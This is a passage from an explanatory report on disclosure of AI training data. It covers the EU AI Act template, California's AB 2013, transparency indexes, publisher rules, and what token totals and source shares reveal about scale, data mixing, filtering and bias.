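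The totals also hide large differences between skills. Training on newspapers raised the score for Norwegian language from 38.3 to 58.2 and for translation from 41.6 to 52.9, but reading comprehension fell from 38.0 to 35.3. Fiction produced the highest score for variety and readability. A publisher of novels could fairly object that the tests hardly reward storytelling, which matters a good deal if a government uses the scores to decide who receives compensation. The researchers call for new tests that cover creative writing and plot.

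Restricted text made much less difference to the models that started from Mistral 7B. The extended version scored 483.0 and the base version 480.3, and the researchers say further testing is needed to establish whether the difference is statistically significant. They suggest that Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that adding more had little effect, or that its training data may have included similar material. They could not decide between these explanations because Mistral had not disclosed its training data. In retrospect, they consider it a flaw that they did not use a model with documented training data, such as OLMo.

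The institutions used chips from AMD, Nvidia and Google, which could have affected the results. To check, each team trained a smaller control model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the base corpus with identical settings. The control models' final prediction errors on held-out text differed by less than 0.05. Hardware is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps between the main models, but it could still contribute to the 2.7-point gap between the two Mistral-based models, since one was trained on Nvidia chips and the other on AMD chips.

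The team published its tests and the scores for every task, prompt and model. It also reported word counts for each of 14 sources before cleaning, after cleaning and in each final corpus. For example, cleaning reduced the restricted newspapers from 14.3 billion words to 9.8 billion, and 9.1 billion of those went into the extended corpus. These counts show much more of the process than Alibaba's four totals do.

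The researchers had always planned to keep the models trained on restricted text private, but they intended to release the base corpus and its models. They had permission to redistribute everything in that corpus. After they shared their findings, some rightsholders cited the results and the rise of generative AI and demanded a new interpretation of their agreements, so the researchers could no longer release the base corpus or its models. They removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained new models on the rest. These performed about as well as the originals, and the researchers released them under a permissive licence. Outsiders can test the new models but cannot obtain either of the models behind the 6.7% figure.

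### How much do developers usually disclose?

Few developers publish as much detail as the Norwegian team. The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers use to score AI companies on what they reveal about how they build their models and how people use them. According to Islam and Zaman, transparency as measured by the index improved in 2024 but declined again in 2025, and gaps persisted in what companies disclose about data and computing power.

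Islam and Zaman took 24 pretraining criteria from the 2025 index and applied them to individual releases instead of companies. They examined 41 releases from 17 model families, found in a search that closed in August 2026. The average release met 8.9 of the 24 criteria, and none met more than 18. The researchers put 14 releases in an open-source group, whose developers share the model's weights as well as training code and data, or enough information to rebuild them. The other 27 provide the weights but limited access to anything else. The table shows how many releases in each group met the main criteria for data.

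| Criterion | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Largest licensed sources | 1 | 13 |
| Composition by language | 2 | 0 |
| Composition by domain | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to reassemble the data | 0 | 14 |
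| A named outsider with access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used access to data and code to form the groups, so the open-source group would score higher on several rows by definition. Some of the zeros also reflect strict criteria. The criterion for outside access requires a developer to name a financially independent party with direct access to the data, so even a corpus that anybody can download may fail. The criterion for overlap requires a figure for every capability test in the paper. Meta described its method for finding overlap in Llama 3.1 and gave results for key benchmarks, but received no credit because it left some benchmarks out.

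The criterion for domains mixes the two meanings of the word. It covers the shares of text such as news, social media or code, but suggests that developers work them out from web addresses. Meta's paper on the first Llama model gave exact shares for seven named sources, including 67% from Common Crawl, 15% from C4 and 4.5% from Wikipedia. Meta earned credit for naming public datasets but not for composition by domain. For Llama 3.1, Meta gave four broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. This breakdown did not earn credit for composition by domain either, and it no longer included any named sources.

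One of the index's criteria is that developers disclose how they paid for any licensed text, and they can meet it simply by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Only one of the 27 open-weight releases met this criterion. Most of the open-source releases did, probably because their developers stated that they had used no licensed data, which can also count as disclosure. Readers cannot tell whether the developers of the other 26 open-weight releases used licensed text without saying so or used none.

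Disclosure does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases in ten families. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, later releases met 28 criteria that their predecessors had missed, and missed 38 that their predecessors had met. DeepSeek scored 6 for its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8.

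A developer's score can stay the same even when what it discloses changes. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit for its description of web crawling, composition by domain and computing hardware. It lost credit for the amount of computing, the provider of the computers, and whether the model derived from an earlier one. A developer can lose credit without deleting anything or changing its practice, if it neither describes the practice again nor states that the old description still applies.

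The researchers used ChatGPT to find evidence in the documents and propose a score for each criterion. One researcher checked every score against the sources, the other then reviewed the results, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Because the second reviewer could see the existing scores, the researchers did not calculate inter-rater agreement, which measures how often people who score independently reach the same answer. They acknowledge that errors may remain.

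This uncertainty affects the comparisons between releases most. Five of the 11 declines were by a single point, so one mistaken score could have produced any of them, whereas all six increases were by at least two points. Without the five one-point declines, there would be as many increases as declines. The difference between criteria is much harder to attribute to mistakes, since the counts for data size and composition by domain differ by 34 releases.

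## What do laws, journals and conferences require?

Until 2025 most developers could decide how much to reveal about their training data. The European Union and California now require many of them to publish a summary. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for people whose writing or personal data a developer might have used, so the summaries contain little that would help a reader judge a research result. Journals and conferences write their rules for such readers, but most accept licence restrictions as a reason for withholding data.

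### The EU template

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many kinds of task. The requirement applies to free and open-source models too, but a team that publishes a paper and keeps its model private does not have to publish a summary. Developers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025).

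| Part of the template | What the developer must publish | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | A broad size range for each medium (text, images, audio, video), types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact totals and the share of each source |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
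| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and in which medium | The rightsholders, the works and the amount |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped web pages | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, types of site, the largest web domains | All other web domains, individual pages |
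| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated the data | The amount |
| Other sources | A description in words | Anything more specific |
| Processing | How the developer respected owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

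The size ranges are very wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The Polish corpus of 44.5 billion tokens and the Olmo 3 pool of about 9 trillion would both fall in the middle range. The template doesn't require sampling weights either, so a correctly completed summary can reveal less about composition than Alibaba's four totals did.

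A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer uses in that medium. A developer using 2 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every public text dataset above 60 billion tokens.

The template requires the least detail about licensed data. In the invented newspaper study, the team would tick one box to say it had licensed some data and another to say the data were text. It would not have to name the 40 newspapers or mention that they supplied 5 billion tokens. Droste and colleagues disclosed considerably more about the Genios articles in Soofi S.

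### Which websites go unlisted?

For pages that a developer scraped itself, the template requires a list of the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 20 domains would have to list two of them, and a small company one.

| Rank | Site | Tokens | Large company lists it | Small company lists it |
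|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encyclopedia | 400 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Discussion forum | 250 million | Yes | No |
| 3 | National newspaper | 90 million | No | No |
| 4 | Medical advice site | 60 million | No | No |
| 5–20 | Sixteen local newspapers and blogs | 200 million in total | No | No |

The national newspaper supplied 9% of the text but is on neither list. The local newspapers could be missing even if the developer had copied every article they published, because the ranking depends on the amount of text taken from a site, not on the share of the site that was copied.

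Real crawls cover far more sites. For a crawl of a million domains, a large company would list 100,000 and a small one only 1,000. If the second-largest site supplied half as much text as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on, the longer list would account for 84% of the text and the shorter one for 52%. The largest site would then supply about 7% of the text. C4 drew far less on any one site, so the lists would probably cover much less of a corpus like that.

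The list also excludes web pages that the developer obtained from somebody else's public dataset, such as Common Crawl. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would name that dataset and list no web domains. If the developer also gave the version, outsiders could look up which pages it started with, but not which ones it kept after filtering.

Owners of unlisted sites can ask the developer directly. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a particular web domain and trained on them, but developers are free to refuse. An answer would give rightsholders a limited form of membership access. Even if a developer confirmed that it had trained on works from a domain, a journalist would not know whether her own article was among them.

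### What can the AI Office enforce?

The duty to publish the summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's FAQ, they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

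The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that fails to publish a proper summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

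These powers are much stronger than the checks the AI Office intends to make. It may verify that a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not go through the corpus work by work or determine whether a developer used a specific text. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book would still have to go to mediation or court herself.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with its copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers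 that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Have developers complied?

Compliance was poor in the first months. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released major models in the second half of 2025, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything they published about the training data. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Google's and Mistral's descriptions were slightly longer. None followed the template, although all three companies had signed a code of practice under the AI Act.

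The most systematic evidence comes from a study by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its contact details. Each check measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the check's importance. The researchers average the weighted scores into percentages and convert those into grades from A+ to F.

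In January 2026, researchers could find only five of the training-data summaries required by the AI Act to score. One of the five was a Microsoft document that resembled the template for these summaries but was not presented as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
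| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

A high grade means that a developer completed the template well, which may not require it to disclose much. Bria AI had very little to report because it trained only on licensed data, and it still earned an A for usefulness. The method also penalises developers for leaving optional fields blank, so an imperfect score does not prove a breach of the law. The overall percentages are hard to reproduce. They are supposed to be averages of the section scores, but SmolLM3's overall score for usefulness is 86%, while its section scores average about 70%. The researchers may have weighted the sections without saying so. The grades are probably good enough to distinguish Apertus from Phi-4, but differences of a few points mean little.

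By August 2026 there were many more summaries, but they were generally worse. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports typical grades of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness for the 38 summaries it scored. The lab's later, undated list, *Discovered Public Summaries*, has 44 entries.

The count of 20 missing summaries depends on how one reads the rules. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol, but it plans to treat such models as separate in future.

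The missing web domains are less open to interpretation. No developer had named the specific sites it crawled. Some may have had none to list because they used only public datasets, but probably not all. Most developers that named Common Crawl did not give the version. The AI Accountability Lab also objects to vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether Microsoft used it.

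Developers have said little in response. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The Apertus team met the researchers, confirmed the problems the researchers had found and promised to address them in its next summary. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral in August whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

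In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small open-source teams can complete the template, wealthy companies can too. This is convincing on cost, but a team that trains on public datasets has fewer suppliers to protect and less reason to fear a lawsuit.

### Would fuller summaries reveal trade secrets?

The European Commission defends the template as a compromise. The AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and it requires the Commission to take trade secrets into account. The Commission therefore asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It asked for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed.

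This reasoning works for a publisher that negotiated its own licence. It works less well for a freelance journalist whose publisher sold her articles, and it doesn't help a scientist find out whether licensed news improved a model.

*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, argues against the template. Open Future had drafted an alternative with the Mozilla Foundation. Open Future wanted exact figures for size and composition, more about licensed data, and a list of the top 5% or 100,000 web domains for each medium. The official template has one list, which must be "representative" across media, but it doesn't explain how to compare them. If a developer scrapes 90 text sites and 10 video sites and ranks them by file size, video sites could take all ten places on the list, leaving out every text site.

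In its later article, Open Future argues that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the major developers all train on essentially the same public data. It expects their lists of web domains to be almost identical. Nobody can confirm this until developers publish the lists, and the open corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined differed considerably in their largest sites. Even if the lists differ, though, much of a developer's skill lies in filtering text and choosing sampling weights, which the template doesn't require developers to disclose. They have a stronger reason to keep those methods secret than to withhold the names of websites.

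The EU may revisit some of these questions. The Commission sought views until 3 November on the use of protected works in AI and on copyright in scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post on their websites a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), how the developer processed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

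California requires more detail about licensed data than the EU does, but less about web pages, because it does not require a list of web domains. In California, the team in the newspaper study would have to identify the sources or owners of its datasets, though a high-level summary might name the archive and not all 40 newspapers. There is no standard form, so summaries are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each posted a statement in its own format that described sources mainly by broad category.

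xAI filed its lawsuit over trade secrets in December 2025, and also argued that the law compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, were distinctive. The refusal was a preliminary ruling and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

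### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these fall short in their requirements, their enforcement and their effect on behaviour. They call the first problem the specification gap. The laws require documentation, but a writer checking the training data for her own work, or a researcher checking it for test questions, needs membership access. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires such access.

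Enforcement is weaker in California than in the EU. AB 2013, the state's disclosure law, names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably act under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. A developer might reasonably decide that breaking the disclosure law is safer than publishing evidence that could be used against it in a copyright suit.

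Shen and colleagues compare statements about training data with food labels in the United States, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Regulators can test food in a laboratory, but they usually cannot verify a statement about training data from the model alone.

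Accurate summaries would not close the impact gap. Consumers may not understand them, or may find that every good model uses the same kinds of data. Companies may also comply without improving anything. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it was less risky for companies than omitting it. Similarly, a developer could declare that all its datasets may contain copyrighted material.

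This last objection matters less for scientific readers, who do not need consumers to change their habits. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them. The AI Accountability Lab already interprets the summaries, but it has to search for them first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026, *Recommendations*) propose that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

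### Journals and conferences

Publishers can enforce their rules simply by refusing a paper. Their policies differ mainly in what they accept in place of data that authors cannot share.

| Publisher or conference | What authors must do if they cannot share the data |
|---|---|
| PLOS journals | Identify the source and explain how others can apply for access. If others cannot obtain the data in the same way, support the conclusions with an analysis of public data |
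| *Nature* and its sister journals | Tell the editors about the restrictions at submission and explain them in the paper |
| *Science* journals | Tell the editors about the restrictions at submission. The normal rule is that readers can obtain all data needed to assess the conclusions |
| NeurIPS | Explain the absence of open data in a checklist and offer some way to reproduce or verify the main results |
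| ICLR | Nothing specific, though the conference encourages a statement on reproducibility |
| ACL Rolling Review | Complete a checklist that covers licences, documentation and basic statistics for the datasets |

PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, has the most demanding rule, which distinguishes data that anyone can buy from data that only the authors can obtain. The newspaper team could comply by naming the archive and explaining how to get a licence, provided that other researchers could get one on the same terms. Alibaba could not do this for its marketplace records, so it would need to publish, along with its original result, a retest showing that its conclusions also hold on public data.

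*Nature* and *Science* leave more to their editors. In a typical statement in a *Nature* journal, the authors explain that they used the data under licence and that readers may request the data with the owner's permission. Readers then know whom to ask, but the owner can refuse.

Machine-learning conferences are more lenient about data. Under the 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors may answer "no" to the question about open data and code, and reviewers should not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution. For a new language model, authors can provide access to the model instead of a way to rebuild it. The newspaper team could therefore release its two models without releasing the articles. Reviewers could confirm the three-point difference, but they could not check whether the newspapers had printed the test questions.

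None of these rules requires authors to give an independent outsider access to withheld training data, even where the law would allow such access for verification. Conference reviewers normally have a few weeks to read several papers, so checking the data would probably need a separate arrangement.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Developers can meet it without releasing their training data, but they must release the model's parameters, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

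This data information must completely describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. The developer must also list all training data that are public or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them. The definition thus adopts the distinction in *Training data access* between making data available and disclosing what they are.

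A confidentiality clause could therefore prevent a model from qualifying, while an ordinary ban on redistribution would not. Soofi S's developers named Genios, so other teams know where to seek a licence. Alibaba did not name its general corpora, which alone would make it fail the test.

Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, object that users need the data itself to fully study and change a model. For instance, someone who wanted to retrain Soofi S without one newspaper would first have to buy the archive. Supporters of the definition reply that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on medical records or other text that nobody may lawfully publish. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "substantially equivalent", so it provides no way to decide whether Ben's rebuilt model came close enough to the original.

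## What does an aggregate report preserve, and what does it lose?

The laws and conference rules on training data mostly allow a summary in place of the text. Whether a summary is enough depends on how the reader wants to use it. Totals and shares are good evidence of how large a corpus is, but they are almost useless for finding a particular passage in it. The table covers eight uses of a report that gives only token totals and the share of each source or subject.

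| Use | Are totals and shares enough? | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging scale | Mostly | The filters, and how often the model went through the text |
| Judging language coverage | Only roughly | A sample, and somebody who reads the language |
| Planning a similar mix | Partly | Sampling weights, stored size of each source, length of training |
| Studying bias | No | Documents to read |
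| Ruling out contamination | No | Dates, or a search of the text for test questions |
| Tracing memorised text | No | The text, or a way to search it |
| Checking licences | No | The sources and their terms |
| Re-running the study | No | The same files |

### Scale and language coverage

A total is nearly all a reader needs to judge whether a team had enough text for its model. But the total counts only the text the team kept, which depends heavily on how it processed the pages. *AICC* (2025) used two programs to extract text from the same Common Crawl snapshots, then applied identical filters. One version came to 372 billion tokens, 17% more than the other's 317 billion.

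Filters make a much larger difference to the total. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. A rule that pages must contain a few common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens, while the full set of filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, kept 2.1%. Two developers could therefore collect the same pages and correctly report token totals that differ 24-fold. Developers can explain such differences without releasing the text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list what each step removed, including 40% of the documents for their length and 22% for their symbols.

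Totals for a single language are less reliable, because a program usually decides which language a page is in. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, all cleaned with the same procedure. The Slovak part has 26.5 million documents averaging 438 words, or about 11.6 billion words in total. They gave an AI agent tools for counting and sampling documents and let it read up to 300 documents per run. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the agent had flagged.

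In each of three runs, the agent found the same content farm, a mass of machine-generated pages on Firebase, a web-hosting service. The farm supplied 5.3% of the documents and, because its pages were long, 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the documents. The pages passed FineWeb2's filters because they looked like Slovak and were not near-copies of one another. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages defective, compared with 2 of 25 pages chosen at random. These samples are small, but the count of 1.4 million farm pages is exact.

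A reader who saw only "Slovak, 11.6 billion words" would have no reason to suspect this. A list of web domains might raise suspicion, but somebody would still have to read the pages. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 from the farm, enough to expose it. It would probably miss the Czech pages that FineWeb2 had labelled as Slovak, because the agent's search for them matched only 0.12% of the corpus.

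### What a table of totals determines

Readers can sometimes use totals to set limits on a number that a paper omits. *IndustryLLM* doesn't report how much of each industrial row Alibaba's models rewrote, but it does give the total, about 20 billion tokens. The rows hold 25 billion tokens (web), 5 billion (technical sources) and 10 billion (marketplace records). Since the last two hold only 15 billion together, at least about 5 billion of the rewritten tokens must be in the web row.

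Let w, t and m be the rewritten tokens, in billions, in the web, technical and marketplace rows. Then:

w + t + m = 20, where 0 ≤ w ≤ 25, 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ m ≤ 10

The amount of rewritten text in the web row, w, is at least 20 − 5 − 10 = 5, if Alibaba rewrote everything in the other two rows, and at most 20, if it rewrote nothing in them. The table therefore shows only that Alibaba's models wrote between 20% and 80% of the web row. They could have written any share of either of the other two rows, from none to all.

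Alibaba used a model to transform some of the marketplace records, so w must be below 20, but the paper does not give its value. All the totals are also rounded.

The range is too wide to show whether the "web" text in this corpus was mainly written by people or mainly rewritten by a model. Alibaba could have answered this without disclosing any licensed text by publishing the rewritten amounts for two of the rows, since the third would follow by subtraction.

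### Planning a similar mix

The shares of different kinds of text in the training data are worth publishing because they affect how well a model performs. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They trained hundreds of tiny models on different mixes to predict which mix would give the best scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

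The researchers then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The average score on nine tests was 51.6% with the corpus's natural shares of topics and formats, and 54.6% with the optimised shares.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 64 domains while developing Olmo 3. Their models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The best mix beat natural proportions by 12.0% on a measure of how well a model predicts correct answers, and it reached the same performance in about a third of the training steps.

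A data mix that works for one purpose may not suit another. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the best for HellaSwag had more about hobbies and fashion. A team that copies published shares therefore needs to know which tests the original team chose its mix for.

A team that copies the source shares also needs to know how much text the original team had. The number of passes a model makes through a source is the total number of training tokens multiplied by the source's share, divided by the source's stored tokens. In the invented newspaper study, that is 100 billion × 5% ÷ 5 billion, or one pass. If Ben had the same amount of news and used the same 5% share to train a model on 2 trillion tokens, the model would make 20 passes through the news.

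Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how badly this can mislead. They mixed a large web corpus with 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles and looked for the mix that trained a model to best predict unseen Wikipedia text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mix in a run one-sixteenth as long differed from the best mix for the full run by 85 percentage points. Also cutting the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, which kept the number of passes the same, reduced the error to 10 points. With medical abstracts in place of Wikipedia, the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15. A newspaper archive is far larger than either collection, so Ben's error would probably be smaller.

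The published proportions of a data mix may partly reflect what data the team happened to own. When Chen and colleagues limited how often a mix could repeat a source, the best proportions changed considerably. The relative importance of domains also shifts as the amount of data grows, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026).

Published sampling weights can still save another team a lot of work. Each time Chen and colleagues added, removed or revised sources, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recalculated only the rest. This preserved 95% of the improvement they would have got by recalculating all the weights, and took 74% fewer trial models. Ben could likewise keep the original team's weights for web pages and code, and adjust only the share of news.

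He could also compare candidate mixes on small models first. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora and found that comparing results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

### What does "web, 80%" leave out?

The experiments on mixing show that a line such as "web, 80%" is too coarse, since changing the topics and formats within the web text alone improved results by three points. A developer could fix that by publishing a finer breakdown. Wettig and colleagues tested how much such a breakdown would preserve.

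The researchers started with two quality filters, programs that score web pages so that a team can keep the best. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fastText scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The researchers measured the share of each topic and format among the pages each filter selected. They then built new training sets with the same shares but picked the pages within each category at random, which is the best anyone could do with only an aggregate report of the filtered corpus.

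| Training set | Average score, FineWeb-Edu | Average score, DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus, no quality filter | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random pages with the filter's topic shares | 52.4 (29% of the gain) | 51.8 (9%) |
| Random pages with the filter's format shares | 52.5 (33%) | 52.0 (16%) |
| Random pages with both | 53.8 (84%) | 52.8 (35%) |
| Pages the filter selected | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Many aggregate reports give topic shares at most. Topic shares alone recovered less than a third of the benefit of either filter, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fastText. Publishing format shares as well would have preserved most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit but only about a third of DCLM-fastText's, which depended more on choosing the right pages within each category.

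The percentages are rough because each is one small gain divided by another. Magnusson and colleagues repeated their 1-billion-parameter runs with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tests for some corpora. An average over nine tests should vary less, but the difference between 29% and 33% is still too small to mean anything.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had already found large effects from filtering in bigger models. In *DataComp-LM*, they compared filters on a common pool of Common Crawl text, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% when only the details of the quality filter changed. An aggregate report would have described all of these corpora as "web, 100%". With "web, 80%", the range might be narrower because the other 20% would be the same, but a reader still could not tell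 which end of the range a corpus was nearer.

Even the program that turns a web page into plain text can affect which pages end up in the training data. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three such programs on the same pages and applied the same filters to the results. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. Three 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on one version of the data, scored between 41.2 and 42.6 on a standard set of tests, a difference that may be noise.

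The researchers then trained three models on a mix of 20% text from pages containing tables and 80% ordinary web text, changing only the program that extracted the tables. On questions about tables, the models scored 11.9%, 3.7% and 1.6%. The program used for the lowest-scoring model generally removes tables altogether. An aggregate report would have listed "pages with tables, 20%" for all three models, although one was trained on almost no tables.

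Work by Mohri and colleagues suggests that filters may matter less for very large training runs. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, going through the text many times. The unfiltered sample did worst when they used little computing power, but with enough, models of at least 330 million parameters predicted text better after training on it than on any filtered version. For all of Common Crawl, they estimate that unfiltered text would start to give better results than text from one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training runs.

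Readers of an aggregate report on present models lose a great deal by not knowing the filter, though if the researchers are right, readers of some future report will lose little. The result might not hold for test scores, since the researchers mainly measured how well models predict text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that quality filters can raise test scores without improving a model's predictions of high-quality text.

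### Studying bias

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 open corpora represent African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. "He be driving", for example, uses a verb form that mainstream American English lacks. The researchers used a classifier to count the documents written mainly in this variety. Among corpora drawn entirely from Common Crawl, the share of such documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to about 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. An aggregate report would not show this 200-fold difference if it listed both corpora only as "web, 100%".

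Filtering probably explains part of the gap. FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages, while RedPajama-v2 applies few filters. When the researchers tested 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

A developer could run the same classifier on a withheld corpus and publish the count, but it would be misleading. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier flagged in C4. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

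The readers also found problems that the researchers could not have detected automatically. In the standard version of C4, they thought 51% of the texts that did contain such features were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the variety on social media. The readers rated 28.9% as inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These two figures are weak evidence, because the readers agreed little about what was appropriate and no better than chance about stereotypes. They agreed much more often about whether a native speaker had written a text.

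The researchers could not do any of this work for GPT-4o or Llama 3 because they could not get the training data. A developer that withholds a corpus could still let native speakers read it and publish their findings, which token totals cannot replace.

### Contamination and memorised text

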